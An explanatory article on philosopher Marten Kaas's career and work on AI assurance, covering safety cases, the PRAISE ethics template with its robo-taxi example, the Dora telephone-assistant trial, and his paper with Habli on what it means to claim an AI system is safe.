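# Marten H. L. Kaas: career and work on assuring the ethics and safety of AI

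## Education, the York research post and the move to Berlin

Marten H. L. Kaas is a philosopher of artificial intelligence (AI). He works mainly on how developers can justify a claim that an AI system is safe or ethically acceptable, and on whether engineers can train machines to behave ethically on their own. Kaas took a doctorate at University College Cork in Ireland, worked as a researcher at the University of York in England, and then moved to Berlin. In his York papers, nearly all of them co-written, he uses a tool from safety engineering called the assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a desired property when people use it in a stated context. He began writing about ethical machines before he went to York, and wrote that work alone.

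Kaas holds bachelor's and master's degrees in biology and philosophy from McMaster University in Canada, according to Science of Intelligence's profile *Marten Kaas*, which gives no years for them. His earliest listed publications are two short book reviews, published in 2018 in the philosophy journal *Dialogue*. Both books deal with questions that biologists and philosophers share. Paul Humphreys's *Emergence* is about how wholes come to have properties that their parts lack. *The Multiple Realization Book*, by Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, is about whether things with very different physical make-ups can have the same mental states.

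For his doctorate at Cork, Kaas turned to machine ethics, the attempt to make machines' own decisions and behaviour ethical. He examined which machine learning techniques best suit that purpose and settled on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The university's record for Kaas (2022), *Implementing machine ethics*, dates the 174-page thesis to 2022 and lists Joel Walmsley as the adviser, but does not show when Kaas began. A book chapter on the same subject had come out in 2021.

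### The York programme

At York, Kaas worked for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which studied how to show that robots and other autonomous systems are safe. According to the *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018), Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that supports engineering safety, contributed £10 million under a five-year contract from January 2018, and the university added about £2 million for management and leadership. The organisers intended other organisations to carry out significant parts of the programme. They reasoned that a separate solution for each country would be of little use because robots have to work across borders, and shipping was their clearest example.

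The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* lists the programme as running from 2018 to 2023, with 26 demonstrator projects worldwide, 169 peer-reviewed papers and more than 1,000 people trained. These are the university's own figures, and they measure activity rather than improvements in robot safety, which are harder to count. In spring 2024 the programme's two funders launched a successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes as a £10 million partnership.

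Science of Intelligence gives no dates for Kaas's time at York either, but two papers help narrow them down. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) lists Kaas under the same affiliation as three York researchers; the journal received it in December 2022 and accepted it in May 2023. A later paper, received by its journal in January 2024 and accepted that May, still gives a York address and email for Kaas. So he was at York by the spring of 2023 at the latest, and probably until early 2024. The later date is less certain because academics often leave an old address on a paper after changing jobs.

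Part of his research there was on transparency, roughly how far people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result. Kaas tried to clarify the concept, its connection to safety assurance, and how it can help or hinder ethical principles. For example, records detailed enough to explain a medical system's advice might also expose patients' private information. The other part was a practical trial in which he helped assess whether Dora, an automated voice agent that talks with patients, was ethically acceptable.

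### Assurance cases, safety cases and GSN

Engineers came to write safety arguments because an older way of regulating had failed them. In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) describe that approach in industries such as railways, nuclear power and petrochemicals. Systems were changed largely after accidents, and regulators set specific technical requirements for manufacturers and operators. Companies learned to meet these requirements without necessarily understanding their own risks. The regulators could not keep pace with new technology, so the rules also held back innovation. After several major accidents, and as governments privatised public industries, companies still had to comply with the standards, but they also had to show that they had looked for the risks in their systems and had them under control.

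They show it with a safety case, which is an argument that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. Hardly any complex system is free of all risk, so somebody has to decide how likely and how severe a harm is tolerable. The context matters because a machine that is safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. Kaas and Habli don't credit safety cases alone for better safety, because more active management and a stronger safety culture were introduced alongside them.

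Their paper mentions an elevator whose steel cables could bear a hundred times the weight of the car and any load in it. A small safety case can be built around that fact. Its top claim is that the elevator is acceptably safe to carry passengers in a particular office building. Two sub-claims support it. The first is that the cables will hold the heaviest load the car can take, and the evidence is a laboratory test of their strength. The second is that an emergency brake would stop the car if a cable snapped, and the evidence is the record of a trial in which engineers released the car and the brake caught it.

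Suppose an inspector points out that the laboratory tested new cables, while the building's cables are fifteen years old and the shaft is damp. The test result is still true, but it no longer supports the sub-claim, so the owner needs a further sub-claim about corrosion, backed by inspection records. Philosophers call such evidence defeasible, meaning that it gives good reason to believe something until new information undercuts it. Much of the value of a safety case comes from letting the inspector see which step to challenge.

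In a case with hundreds of claims, prose makes those steps hard to find. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York developed in the 1990s, shows the argument as a diagram. Each claim, or "goal", goes in a rectangle, with the top claim at the head of the page and arrows running down to its sub-claims. A parallelogram holds the strategy, which is the engineer's reason for dividing up the claim in that way (for the elevator, perhaps to take each way the car might fall in turn). Circles at the bottom represent the evidence, and side boxes record the context, such as the type of building and the number of passengers. GSN makes it fairly obvious when a claim has no support, though it does not make the argument any stronger.

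Engineers who write many such cases find that the same structures recur, so they save them as argument patterns, which are reusable templates with blanks for the details of a particular system. An elevator company with forty buildings, for example, would reuse a template for each one.

The same reasoning can be applied beyond safety. A safety case is one kind of assurance case, with a top claim about safety. AI researchers had already proposed putting ethical acceptability in the place of safety, and *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) turns that proposal into a worked template called PRAISE. *Assurance* also has a looser meaning in AI policy, which can mislead. *Fair by design* (2024), a preprint that Kaas wrote with others, points out that Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation used the word for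 building trust or confidence in AI systems generally, and not necessarily for a structured argument of this sort.

### Porter, Habli and McDermid

Kaas worked repeatedly with three York colleagues, two of them engineers. John McDermid has been Professor of Software Engineering at York since 1987. According to the University of York's *Project team* page, written while the programme was running, he directed the programme, had advised companies and government agencies including Rolls-Royce and NASA, and sat on the board of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. He now directs the successor centre. McDermid also co-wrote the PRAISE paper.

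Ibrahim Habli is a computer scientist who specialises in safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill people or do serious damage. He co-led the programme's research and had earlier worked with the National Health Service on assuring digital tools for patient care. The same page lists him as a Reader, a senior academic rank below professor, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* gives his later position as professor and research director of the new centre. Habli has worked with Kaas on the widest range of subjects, as a co-author of the PRAISE paper and the Dora study and the only co-author of *Assuring AI safety*.

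Zoe Porter is the other philosopher. She took her doctorate in York's philosophy department and then joined the programme as a research associate in computer science, with interests in moral responsibility and the ethical assurance of AI. Before that she was chief speechwriter at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a British public body. The PRAISE paper has four authors, with Porter first and Kaas last. Kaas is first and corresponding author on *Ethics in conversation*, the Dora study, with Porter, Habli, Ernest Lim, Aisling Higham and Sarah Khavandi. It appeared in the proceedings of a July 2023 symposium on trustworthy autonomous systems.

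### Berlin

By February 2025 Kaas was in Berlin. Science of Intelligence's *Reflecting on Ethics* (2025) lists him, with the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes and Thomas Schmidt, as a scientific organiser of a five-day winter school on the ethics of neuroscience and AI held that month. He therefore moved between early 2024 and the start of 2025.

Science of Intelligence is a research cluster in which biologists, psychologists, roboticists and philosophers study what intelligent behaviour in animals, people and machines has in common, often by building robots that imitate living things. Kaas is a postdoctoral researcher on its Project 19. The cluster's *Ethics of intelligence* describes the project as a study of the ethical issues that the cluster's own research raises. Haynes leads the project with Christa Thöne-Reineke.

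The cluster does basic research, which is difficult to assess ethically. An assurance case is an argument about a system in a stated context of use, but a study of how fish swarm or how a robot hand grips has no particular use yet. The project describes this difficulty using David Collingridge's idea that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and that by the time they are plain, the technology is too entrenched to change easily.

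In a 2024 study, Dafna Burema, Mattis Jacobs and Filip Rozborski had already asked researchers at a German AI cluster how they saw their responsibilities. The study, which Science of Intelligence lists under Project 19, used focus groups with 21 people. The participants had trouble saying what they were responsible for and pointed to many factors outside their control. They openly accepted responsibility only for the work immediately in front of them. The project therefore suggested trying methods that get researchers to think further ahead, and giving them tools, such as documentation, that prompt ethical reflection during everyday work.

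Kaas's task looks like a continuation of the second suggestion. According to Berlin Science Week's undated profile *Marten Kaas*, he is developing an ethics process for the cluster's basic research and guidelines to help researchers keep their practices ethically acceptable. He also examines the ethical implications of the cluster's research. His work is part of a larger system of oversight, which Science of Intelligence's *Ethics Advisory Board* divides into three levels: a board of outside experts that audits the research every year, an internal responsibility committee, and an ethics research team. The board's chair, the philosopher Vincent Müller, had also been on the expert panel of a York project that involved Porter, Habli and McDermid. PhilPeople's list of Kaas's publications includes nothing on the ethics process itself, so its steps remain unknown, as does whether researchers have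 changed anything because of it.

His exact employer is less clear. The cluster still listed him on Project 19 in October 2026, while PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, listed him in June 2026 as a postdoctoral researcher at Charité Universitätsmedizin Berlin, the city's university hospital. These could easily be the same job. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *EXC 2002/2* names Charité as a partner of the cluster, and Science of Intelligence's profile *John-Dylan Haynes* places Kaas's project leader at both Charité and Humboldt. But neither listing of Kaas mentions the other position, and the listings would also fit two part-time posts.

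The cluster post may not last much longer. *Current DFG Cluster funding concludes* (Science of Intelligence, 2025) reports that the German Research Foundation decided on 22 May 2025 not to extend the cluster's funding. Some of the cluster's subprojects are due to run until 2027, but Project 19 is due to finish in 2026.

### Publications

PhilPeople leaves out co-authors' names, which makes the joint papers look like Kaas's alone. The list below shows which papers are joint and adds the thesis and *Fair by design*, both missing from PhilPeople.

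| Year | Work | Where it appeared | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Reviews of *Emergence* and *The Multiple Realization Book* | *Dialogue* | Sole |
| 2021 | *Raising Ethical Machines* | Book chapter, IGI Global | Sole |
| 2022 | *Implementing machine ethics* | Doctoral thesis, University College Cork | Sole |
| 2023 | *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern* | *AI and Ethics* | Joint, fourth of four |
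| 2023 | *Ethics in conversation* | Symposium on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | Lead, six authors |
| 2023 | *Transcendence: Measuring Intelligence* | *Journal of Science Fiction and Philosophy* | Sole |
| 2024 | *Assuring AI safety* | *AI and Ethics* | Lead, with Habli |
| 2024 | *The perfect technological storm* | *Ethics and Information Technology* | Sole |
| 2024 | *Fair by design* | Preprint | Joint |
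| 2025 | *Simulating Moral Exemplars* | Book chapter, Wiley-Blackwell | Sole |
| 2025 | *A Cross-Cultural Examination of Fairness Beliefs in Human-AI Interaction* | Book chapter, Edward Elgar | Joint |

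## A template for arguing that a use of AI is ethically acceptable

The top claim of PRAISE is that using a particular AI system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues base their definition of "ethically acceptable" on the idea of a social contract. A use is acceptable if no affected stakeholder could reasonably object to it. Affected stakeholders are the groups who benefit from the system, bear its risks, or have their autonomy constrained by it.

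This standard is more demanding than a simple cost-benefit analysis, which could approve a system that saves a million commuters ten minutes a day and ruins fifty people, because all those minutes add up. Under PRAISE the fifty can object, and a large total gain for everyone else isn't enough to override their objection. But objections have to be reasonable. PRAISE follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in assuming that people aren't only seeking their own advantage, but want terms that others with the same aim could not reject. A pedestrian who would be more likely to be hit by a driverless car could reasonably object, but a taxi firm that only wants to protect its monopoly could not.

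Porter led the writing of the paper, and Habli and McDermid contributed much of the material on assurance cases and the diagrams. Kaas wrote the discussion of transparency, which an earlier draft had left for future research.

### The 4+1 principles

Between 2014 and 2019, public and private bodies issued more than 80 sets of ethical principles for AI. Porter and colleagues think that four principles from medical ethics cover most of what these documents require. Beneficence means that the system should benefit its stakeholders, and non-maleficence that it should not cause them unjustified harm, including injury, discrimination and loss of privacy. Respect for human autonomy means protecting people's capacity to live by their own reasons. Justice requires a fair distribution of benefits, risks and constraints. Transparency is the "+1", a supporting principle that they value for what it makes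 possible.

They also had practical reasons for this choice. Doctors already use the four principles to think through hard cases, so engineers might find them easy to remember too. Other researchers had written argument patterns for single properties such as fairness or explainability. Putting everything in one argument makes it harder for a company to improve one property and overlook that this makes another worse.

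PRAISE differs most from ordinary safety work in its treatment of beneficence. A safety engineer asks whether a machine's risks are tolerable, and usually assumes there is a good reason to build it. PRAISE requires the developer to give that reason and say who benefits.

### Three matrices and a pedestrian

The paper's main example is a driverless "robo-taxi" service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations in an area five miles wide. The service also affects pedestrians, who might include a wheelchair user who crosses the road outside the station every morning. The paper mentions research showing that the vision models in self-driving cars could not yet cope with a wheelchair falling over backwards.

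The assessors first record what she gains. The operator has to describe the benefit, estimate how likely and how large it is, show that the service delivers it, and keep checking for as long as the taxis run. If the claimed benefit is fewer collisions, the evidence might be a comparison with human taxi drivers on the same roads.

The assessors next consider her risks. The obvious one is that a taxi hits her, and they estimate its likelihood and severity much as a safety engineer would. They then look at what the operator has done to reduce it, such as adding wheelchairs to the training data or lowering speeds near the station. The remaining danger, called the residual risk, goes into the second matrix.

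The third matrix covers her autonomy, which the authors divide into five questions:

- Does the system manipulate what she wants?
- Does it distort what she believes, for instance by leading her to think that a taxi has seen her when it hasn't?
- Does it respond to the features of the street that matter to her?
- Has she given informed consent?
- Can she stop it if it goes wrong?

The last two, consent and control, are hard to secure for pedestrians. Nobody can get consent from everyone who crosses a road, so the template allows a trusted regulator to consent on their behalf. Pedestrians also can't operate the taxi's brake, so the taxi must be able to bring itself to a safe state.

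The entries for her and three other stakeholders might look like this. The autonomy matrix includes only people in direct contact with the system.

| Stakeholder | Benefit | Residual risk | Constraint on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a wheelchair | Fewer collisions, if the taxis outperform human drivers | Injury, especially if the taxi misreads her wheelchair | No personal consent; cannot stop the taxi |
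| Passenger | A convenient ride | Injury; stress if the taxi drives erratically | Relies on the taxi's judgement during the ride |
| Replaced taxi driver | None | Lost income and distress | Not assessed |
| Operator | Revenue | Lawsuits, losses and bad publicity | Not assessed |

The authors want the people affected to help fill in the matrices. Otherwise the operator might list benefits that a pedestrian doesn't care about and leave out a danger that worries her.

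### From the matrices to a verdict

The justice argument comes directly below the top claim because it uses the results of the other three arguments. Its first step is to remove unacceptable combinations of roles, an idea that Porter and colleagues take from Sven Ove Hansson's work on ethical risk analysis. Nobody should bear only risk, bear risk for a very small benefit without compensation, or bear risk while their autonomy is intolerably constrained.

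The replaced taxi driver fails the first test, so the operator or the city would have to change the plan, perhaps by offering the driver other work. The pedestrian passes it only if the taxis really do have fewer collisions than human drivers. Otherwise, she too bears only risk. Whether she passes the third test depends on the regulator's consent and the automatic stop. The authors' working assumption is that the operator should not deploy the service if it cannot remove a bad combination.

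The assessors then check whether the service entrenches existing inequalities. Suppose it halves injuries among pedestrians as a whole but raises them among wheelchair users. A single row marked "pedestrians" would show only the improvement. The paper includes the characteristics that British equality law protects, such as disability, age and race, so the assessors have to divide that row and consider wheelchair users separately. This group would be worse off than before on roads that already served it badly, and the operator would have to fix that before going further.

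More than one distribution may pass these checks. To choose among them, the paper proposes reflective equilibrium, a procedure taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. Participants move back and forth between their judgements about the case, general moral principles, and relevant facts, including legal and technical ones. They revise whichever of these seems weakest until nobody wants further changes.

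Suppose engineers have improved the taxi's recognition of wheelchairs, but it still does poorly in heavy rain. The pedestrian first judges that any extra danger to disabled people is unacceptable. The operator wants to run in all weathers and has figures showing that human drivers also hit more wheelchair users in the rain. The pedestrian accepts that it is fair to compare the taxi with the danger on today's streets and softens her judgement, but she still holds that those who gain least should not face the most danger. The operator finds this hard to deny and agrees to suspend the service in heavy rain. If they and the other stakeholders can all accept this arrangement, they have reached equilibrium.

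The operator might have refused. An earlier draft of the paper had the working hypothesis that at least one distribution, and at most a few, would survive the procedure. The procedure doesn't guarantee that any will, and if none does, the top claim has no support.

To stop people from arguing for their own interests, Rawls asked them to reason behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know who they were in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that the owner of a taxi company can forget owning it, and prefer to hold everyone to the shared aim of finding terms that all could accept. They recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on that aim. They warn that without such safeguards, the powerful could use the discussion to put their own interests first.

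### Kaas's part: transparency

Every step so far depends on information that the pedestrian doesn't have. Kaas divides this information into two kinds. Machine transparency concerns the system itself, and assurance transparency concerns the human decisions behind it, such as why engineers chose one dataset over another. In one of the paper's examples, a fleet of robo-taxis keeps failing to yield to a human operator in certain places. Investigators need to know why engineers included or changed some of the training data, which an explanation of one taxi's behaviour on one day would not tell them.

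Besides compromising privacy, disclosure can help attackers by revealing security weaknesses, and a developer can use it to hide an embarrassing decision in thousands of pages. The paper therefore judges transparency by Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, under which information should be sufficient, true, relevant and clear. Kaas and his co-authors concede that they don't yet know how to determine the right amount of information.

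They also left other questions open, such as how to measure psychological harm or a constraint on autonomy, and where to set the threshold for a tolerable risk. Their next step was to try the template on real systems. They said it would count in the template's favour if people could complete it, if it helped them find problems that other methods would not have shown clearly, and if it led to concrete changes that made a system's effects fairer.

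### The Dora study

Kaas led the first such trial, on Dora, a system made by the company Ufonia that telephones patients about routine matters, most often their recovery from cataract surgery. Hospital staff book patients into a Dora clinic and send Ufonia the list. During the call, the software turns the patient's speech into text, classifies what the patient means, chooses a reply and speaks it aloud. Patients with worrying symptoms then go on to a human clinician. By 2023, 12 NHS trusts had commissioned the service.

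As background, Kaas and colleagues summarise earlier evidence of how well Dora did this job. In one study, researchers compared Dora's recommendations after cataract surgery with those of an ophthalmologist who had not seen Dora's. Dora picked out 94% of the patients the ophthalmologist was concerned about (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 86% of the others (its specificity). The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 85% to 98%, so Dora might plausibly miss as few as 2% or as many as 15% of the patients who need attention.

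A separate review looked at 1,015 consecutive calls. Of these, 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of them (60%, or about 44% of everyone Dora called) needed no appointment with a clinician afterwards. The review measured saved appointments rather than how many of the 445 stayed well. In a third study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. Two of Ufonia's representatives in Kaas's trial, Ernest Lim and Aisling Higham, had co-written both the review and the patient survey.

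These figures are not evidence for PRAISE, because how well Dora works as a telephone assistant does not show whether the template is useful. The trial of the template consisted of four workshops in which the paper's six authors, three from York and three from Ufonia, discussed its parts in turn.

They found benefits for every group, though some were much better supported than others. Patients avoid a journey. At one site, the average wait for cataract follow-up had been six weeks before the hospital introduced Dora and set a target of three to four weeks. The hospital saves a modest amount of money. An economic analysis comparing 92 Dora follow-ups with 97 ordinary ones put the saving at about £2,550.

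The benefits for clinicians were more doubtful. The routine calls that Dora takes over may give doctors a rest between hard ones, and a doctor who sees only difficult cases could burn out faster. Trainees would lose some of the ordinary conversations they learn from. Whether doctors gain anything depends largely on how the hospital uses the time Dora frees.

The most interesting results concerned clinicians' autonomy. Patients give only minimal consent to Dora, by staying on the line, but they can hang up. Individual clinicians generally have no say in whether Dora is used, because the hospital decides. They can keep a patient off the list at the start, but they have much less control once Ufonia has the list. Giving them more control would sacrifice some of the benefit of a system that can call all 80 patients on a clinic list at the same time.

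It is also unclear who is liable when Dora makes a mistake. A clinician might be blamed for following a bad recommendation or for ignoring a good one. Kaas and colleagues worry that frontline clinicians could become a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for people who are blamed for a machine's failures although they had little control over it.

Some patients could also lose out, including those who speak little English, are uneasy on the telephone or have complicated needs, though they may benefit indirectly if Dora frees staff to see them sooner. The group suggested offering them a human call instead, giving patients a number to ring with concerns, and reinvesting some of the savings in staff. It also wanted hospitals to spell out for clinicians who is responsible for what.

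### How much did the template contribute?

The trial went fairly well by its own criteria. Six people worked through the template, noticed a problem with clinicians' autonomy that they thought they might otherwise have missed, and proposed specific remedies. But the study does not report that any hospital adopted them. The trial also had no comparison group, and six thoughtful people who spend four workshops on the ethics of a telephone assistant will probably notice something new with almost any method, or with none. A fairer test would give the same system to two similar groups, one using PRAISE and the other an ordinary impact assessment, and compare what they found.

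The group found no clearly unacceptable combination of roles, but only by assuming that the constraints on autonomy were not "undue", which it had failed to settle. It was lenient mainly because NHS clinicians already have little say over the procedures they follow, so Dora might not change much. This reasoning has some merit, since it would be odd to hold Dora to a standard that no other hospital procedure meets. But it would also excuse almost any new constraint in a workplace that already has many.

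Medical ethicists have long complained that the four principles conceal disagreement about what "good" and "justice" mean, and that they include no rule for what to do when the principles conflict. In the earlier draft, Porter and colleagues replied that affected people decide what counts as a benefit or harm to them, and that the justice argument is meant to handle the conflicts. They conceded that the four principles may not capture a universal morality and settled for one that is "universal enough". I think their reply about conflicts only half succeeds, because the template gives people a place to argue about the conflicts but doesn't tell them how to decide.

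Luke Munn has made the broader charge that AI ethics principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. PRAISE is a good answer to "meaningless", because writing down the pedestrian's residual risk beside the evidence for it gives critics something definite to dispute. It is a partial answer to "isolated", since engineers in safety-critical industries already write arguments of this kind. "Toothless" is harder to answer. Safety cases have force largely because regulators in fields such as aviation can refuse to approve a system without a convincing one. Developers and regulators can choose whether to use PRAISE, and a company that dislikes the result can ignore it.

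Kaas and colleagues also acknowledge that the entries in the matrices share no scale. For example, no common unit exists for weighing the journeys patients are saved against a doctor's loss of control. Reflective equilibrium partly avoids this problem because people can agree on a trade-off without a common unit, as a couple does when choosing between a larger flat and a shorter commute. But this depends on the people affected taking part in the decision, as both members of the couple do.

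Patient representatives, hospital managers, regulators and frontline clinicians from outside the team had yet to take part in the Dora workshops. Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia, the company that sells Dora, and the other three were York researchers. The Ufonia employees' knowledge of the product was surely useful, and they did not use the workshops simply to praise it, but these six people cannot establish that no patient could reasonably object. They called their results interim and were planning workshops with a wider range of people. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page now offers the template alongside the university's safety methods, and the only application it lists is the 2023 study of Dora.

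Widening the group raises the question of where to stop. Porter and colleagues ask whether a full assessment should include the people who mine minerals for the hardware, the workers who label the training images, and the future generations who live with the environmental effects. The Dora team left out environmental damage to keep its study manageable. Each such omission makes the template easier to complete but also makes a harmful system more likely to pass.

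## What it means to claim that an AI system is safe

A developer who says that an AI system is safe could be stating a fact, giving an opinion or recommending the system. Kaas and Habli argue that, when a good safety case supports the statement, it is a claim to know something, though the knowledge could turn out to be wrong. They then ask how people who have this knowledge should pass it on to people who don't.

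Their running example comes from intensive care, where patients who can't breathe unaided have a tube in the windpipe connected to a ventilator. Doctors can harm patients by removing the tube too early or too late. An AI system could help by predicting whether a patient is ready to have it removed, based on facts such as how heavily sedated the patient is and which mode the ventilator is in. The system's developer might want to claim that it is acceptably safe for use in a particular hospital.

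### From a test result to knowledge

The argument has four premises:

1. A claim that a system is acceptably safe describes how things are. Value judgements have already fixed what counts as acceptable.
2. A true belief of this kind is knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, and a safety case can provide one.
3. Safety cases use informal arguments, which can give good reasons for a conclusion that is false.
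4. Even if safety cases aimed at certainty, the nature of AI systems would put it out of reach.

For the first premise, suppose the hospital decides that at most 2% of the patients the system classifies as ready may turn out not to be. Choosing 2% is a value judgement about how much harm is tolerable. Whether the system meets that limit is a question of fact. A critic could dispute the value judgement by arguing for a limit of 1%, or dispute the fact by arguing that the real error rate is 4%.

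The second premise needs an account of knowledge. Many philosophers once took knowledge to be justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that people can have such a belief by luck. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time, and a decent reason for it, but doesn't know the time. Kaas and Habli therefore turn to reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. They think that reading and understanding safety test results can be such a process, whereas consulting a stopped clock is not.

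It is hard to tell how reliable that process is, though. Elevator engineers can compare many past safety arguments with how the elevators later performed, but no such record exists for a new kind of AI system. How reliable the process seems also depends on how broadly one describes it, since reading safety cases in general may have a good record while reading them for neural networks in intensive care has almost none. On a reliabilist view, a developer might know that the system is safe and still be unable to show a regulator that they know it.

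The third premise draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who modelled everyday argument on court proceedings. An arguer makes a claim and offers data for it. If the listener can't see how the data support the claim, the arguer adds a warrant, which justifies the step from data to claim. The arguer may also qualify the claim with a word like "probably" and name the conditions that would defeat it.

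In one of the paper's examples, a developer tells a colleague that the ventilator system is safe because it scored 0.94 on a measure called AUC-ROC. The colleague may accept this without a warrant, but a clinician would need one. The score means that the system ranks a randomly chosen ready patient above a randomly chosen unready one 94% of the time. This is a weak warrant for calling the system safe, because the score doesn't depend on where the hospital sets the cut-off for "ready" and so doesn't measure how many unready patients would have their tubes removed. A system could score 0.94 and still break the 2% limit.

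For the fourth premise, Kaas and Habli point out that a learning algorithm may produce behaviour its developers did not intend, and that even those developers may be unable to work out why a neural network gave a particular answer. A system may also be used in a setting that differs from the one it was trained in. For example, a system trained on patients at King's College Hospital in London might misjudge patients in Tokyo. Many companies also adapt the same few foundation models, which are large general models, to their own tasks, so a flaw in one model can spread to the systems built on it.

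This is right, but it doesn't set AI apart, because nobody has infallible knowledge that a bridge or a drug is safe either. The paper's more useful point, made in passing, is that even fallible knowledge of a system's safety is hard to get when the system affects so many people in so many places. Some AI safety claims may therefore not amount to knowledge at all.

### Can anyone keep the facts and values apart?

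In a footnote, Kaas and Habli concede that facts and values may be hard to separate in practice, because two people can disagree about whether the same evidence is sufficient. They maintain only that facts and values are separate in principle.

Suppose that in testing, the ventilator system calls 200 patients ready and is wrong about two of them. That 1% error rate is within the hospital's 2% limit, but with so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. One assessor is satisfied, and another wants to see 2,000 patients first. They accept the same figures and the same limit, but disagree about whether it would be worse to approve a dangerous system or to keep a useful one off the ward for another year. That is a value judgement they still have to make after the limit has been set.

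The hospital could have avoided this dispute by requiring the top of the plausible range to be below 2%, but it can't anticipate every such dispute. Someone will have to decide whether last year's patients are similar enough to this year's, and how much similarity is enough depends partly on what is at stake. So the first premise holds only as far as people have settled these questions beforehand.

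In the NASA memorandum *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, Chen (2025) takes up the same question about safety knowledge but does not mention Kaas and Habli. Chen imagines John, who researches a car thoroughly and says he knows it is safe. Jeanine, an engineer who designed part of the car's safety system, says that neither of them knows this.

Chen thinks both can be right. On this view, knowing that the car is safe means having ruled out the relevant ways it might be unsafe, and which ways are relevant depends on who is speaking. John has to rule out bad crash-test results, while Jeanine also has to think about how her component interacts with the rest of the car. They can still disagree about whose standard is better.

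Kaas and Habli have a simpler explanation for why safety knowledge seems so easy to lose, which is that people can know things and still make mistakes. But Chen's account reveals a danger in passing the knowledge on. A clinician might tell a patient that the hospital knows the ventilator system is safe, meaning that it passed its trial, and the patient might think engineers have ruled out every serious fault. Chen similarly worries that safety regulations can give false confidence to consumers who think the rules are stricter than they are.

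### What to tell a clinician, a patient and a regulator

Kaas and Habli use the Gricean maxims to guide these conversations, as Kaas had already done for transparency in PRAISE. The maxim of quantity requires a speaker to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The maxim of quality rules out statements that the speaker believes are false or lacks evidence for. The other two require relevance and clarity. Kaas and Habli put relevance first because a good answer depends on what the listener already knows.

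In their first imagined exchange, a clinician asks the developer which features of a patient the machine uses. The developer says that it mainly uses the ones a clinician would expect, such as sedation and ventilation mode. The answer is short and free of jargon, and the clinician can compare it with her own practice. Kaas and Habli say the developer could add, at the risk of being irrelevant, that the machine doesn't use age, gender or ethnicity, and that a feature's "importance" is an average over the whole training dataset and doesn't explain any single decision.

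In a later exchange, a regulator asks why age, gender and ethnicity are among the inputs. The developer replies that they were in the training data and the team left them in, but that their importance is close to zero. If this is the same machine, it would have been misleading to tell the clinician that it doesn't use them. An average importance close to zero can also hide a large effect on a small group of patients. The clinician didn't ask about any of this, perhaps because she didn't know she should. A developer who follows the maxim of quantity therefore has to consider what the listener would want to know, as well as what she asked.

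The regulator does better with a second question, asking whether a version without these features performs differently. The developer admits that the team has not trained one and adds that removing the features may not reduce bias. This is a good use of the maxim of quality because the developer volunteers the limits of the evidence.

The patient's exchange is the most troubling. He asks the clinician how she can be sure the system will correctly predict when he is ready. She says that there are always risks, that the machine only assists her and that its predictions are consistent with her own judgement. She adds that she is confident it will get his case right.

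A fallibilist can be confident, and she does mention risk. But she makes a prediction about this patient, and evidence that a system is usually right supports only a claim about patients in general. Her other reason is weaker than it sounds, because a second opinion is most useful when it might differ from the first. The paper opens with a tired clinician whose diagnostic system disagrees with her about whether a patient is heading for a heart attack. A better answer would tell the patient how often the system is wrong about people like him, and what the staff will do if he struggles to breathe after they remove the tube.

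A deeper problem is that Kaas and Habli say these exchanges are meant to persuade the listener that the system is safe, and they rate an exchange partly by how efficiently it does so. They assume that the claim is true and justified, in which case persuading people is much the same as informing them. But the speaker can't simply assume this, because the argument so far has been that safety claims may be false.

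Suppose the developer explains the system so well that the clinician notices it was never tested on patients like hers and refuses to use it. The conversation went very well, but it would count as a failure if the goal were persuasion. Grice's maxims don't require persuasion, and he described the purpose of conversation as an effective exchange of information. A better test would be whether the listener ends up about as confident as the evidence warrants.

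### Extinction and certainty

Kaas and Habli claim that nobody can have infallible knowledge of an AI system's safety, but they allow a trivial exception. Someone who treats harm as all but certain, or as severe enough, can conclude that using the system "will certainly lead to harm". They say that people who worry about existential risk reason from severity, because these people "assign an astronomical severity to the outcome of using AI-enabled systems".

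Kaas and Habli reconstruct the worriers' argument. In it, the likelihood of a superintelligent AI that turns everything into paperclips is infinitesimal at present, but human extinction would be so bad that people must work to prevent it now, and failure to do so will certainly lead to extinction. Kaas and Habli reply that any certainty in this argument comes from a questionable premise.

The passage cites nobody who argues this way, and it doesn't represent the concern well, because many people who worry about extinction think it is far from infinitesimally likely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Someone who accepts that estimate doesn't need to assume astronomical severity to be worried. Earlier in the paper, Kaas and Habli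 cite an overview by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside for the view that AI could lead to catastrophe in many ways, which bears on likelihood as well as severity.

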